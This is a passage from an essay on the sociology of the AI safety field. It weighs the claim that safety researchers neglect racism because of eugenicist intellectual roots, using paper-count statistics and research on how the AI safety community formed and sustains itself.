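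Silva stated in advance which results would contradict the study's expectations, which writers on this subject seldom do. But those expectations concerned only whether safety researchers neglect racism, not why. To explain the neglect, Silva relies on Gebru and Torres. On this view, the neglect results from the researchers' intellectual roots in eugenics.

Part of the gap is due to how the study sorted the papers. Each paper could have only one main class, and research on discrimination counted as ethics by definition, so a paper mainly about racial harm had almost no chance of counting as safety. Silva would answer that the boundary between ethics and safety is the problem, since companies and governments use it to decide which harms are catastrophes. That is a reasonable criticism, but it doesn't show that eugenics produced the boundary.

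The explanation from ancestry also predicts that safety researchers neglect race more than other computer scientists do. Silva found 254 papers that focused on race, 55% of them at the three ethics conferences. The other seven conferences had about 114, or 0.17% of their 67,582 papers. Eight safety papers mention race, which is 0.37% of all safety papers. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because a paper can mention race without focusing on it. But they are no evidence that safety researchers neglect race more than other computer scientists, and no one claims that most computer scientists descend from the Extropians.

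Gebru could reply that the problem extends to the whole field of AI, which she told Torres had always had "eugenicist undertones". If so, safety researchers may share their papers' neglect of race with the rest of their profession, in which case the seven ideologies add nothing to the explanation. A better test would compare safety researchers who came through effective altruism or Less Wrong with colleagues at the same conferences who came through ordinary computer science departments. Gebru and Torres's account predicts a difference between the two groups.

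### How the AI safety community formed

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues make a more limited claim in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. The dblp bibliography lists the paper in the same special issue of *First Monday*, on the ideologies of AI, as Gebru and Torres's paper. Ahmed and colleagues describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a network of people who share commitments, methods and standards of evidence. In Silva's summary of the paper, researchers on alignment, interpretability, evaluation, control and governance share a concern with long-term and catastrophic risk and draw on overlapping sources of funding.

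They study how the community maintains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, all of which can be observed. A newcomer may read a forum, take career advice, enter a contest and receive a grant from a funder who reads the same forum. Each stage gives the newcomer reasons to adopt the community's view of which problems matter most. The fourth premise usually lacks an explanation of how people who never met the founders come to think like them, and this process supplies one.

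The findings support the claim that the field inherited a concern with catastrophic risk. That is much narrower than claiming it inherited extropianism or eugenics. The findings also allow for several origins. Ahmed and colleagues describe communities that merged, and a merged community can take its questions from Bostrom, its money from a Facebook fortune and its methods of comparing charities from GiveWell.
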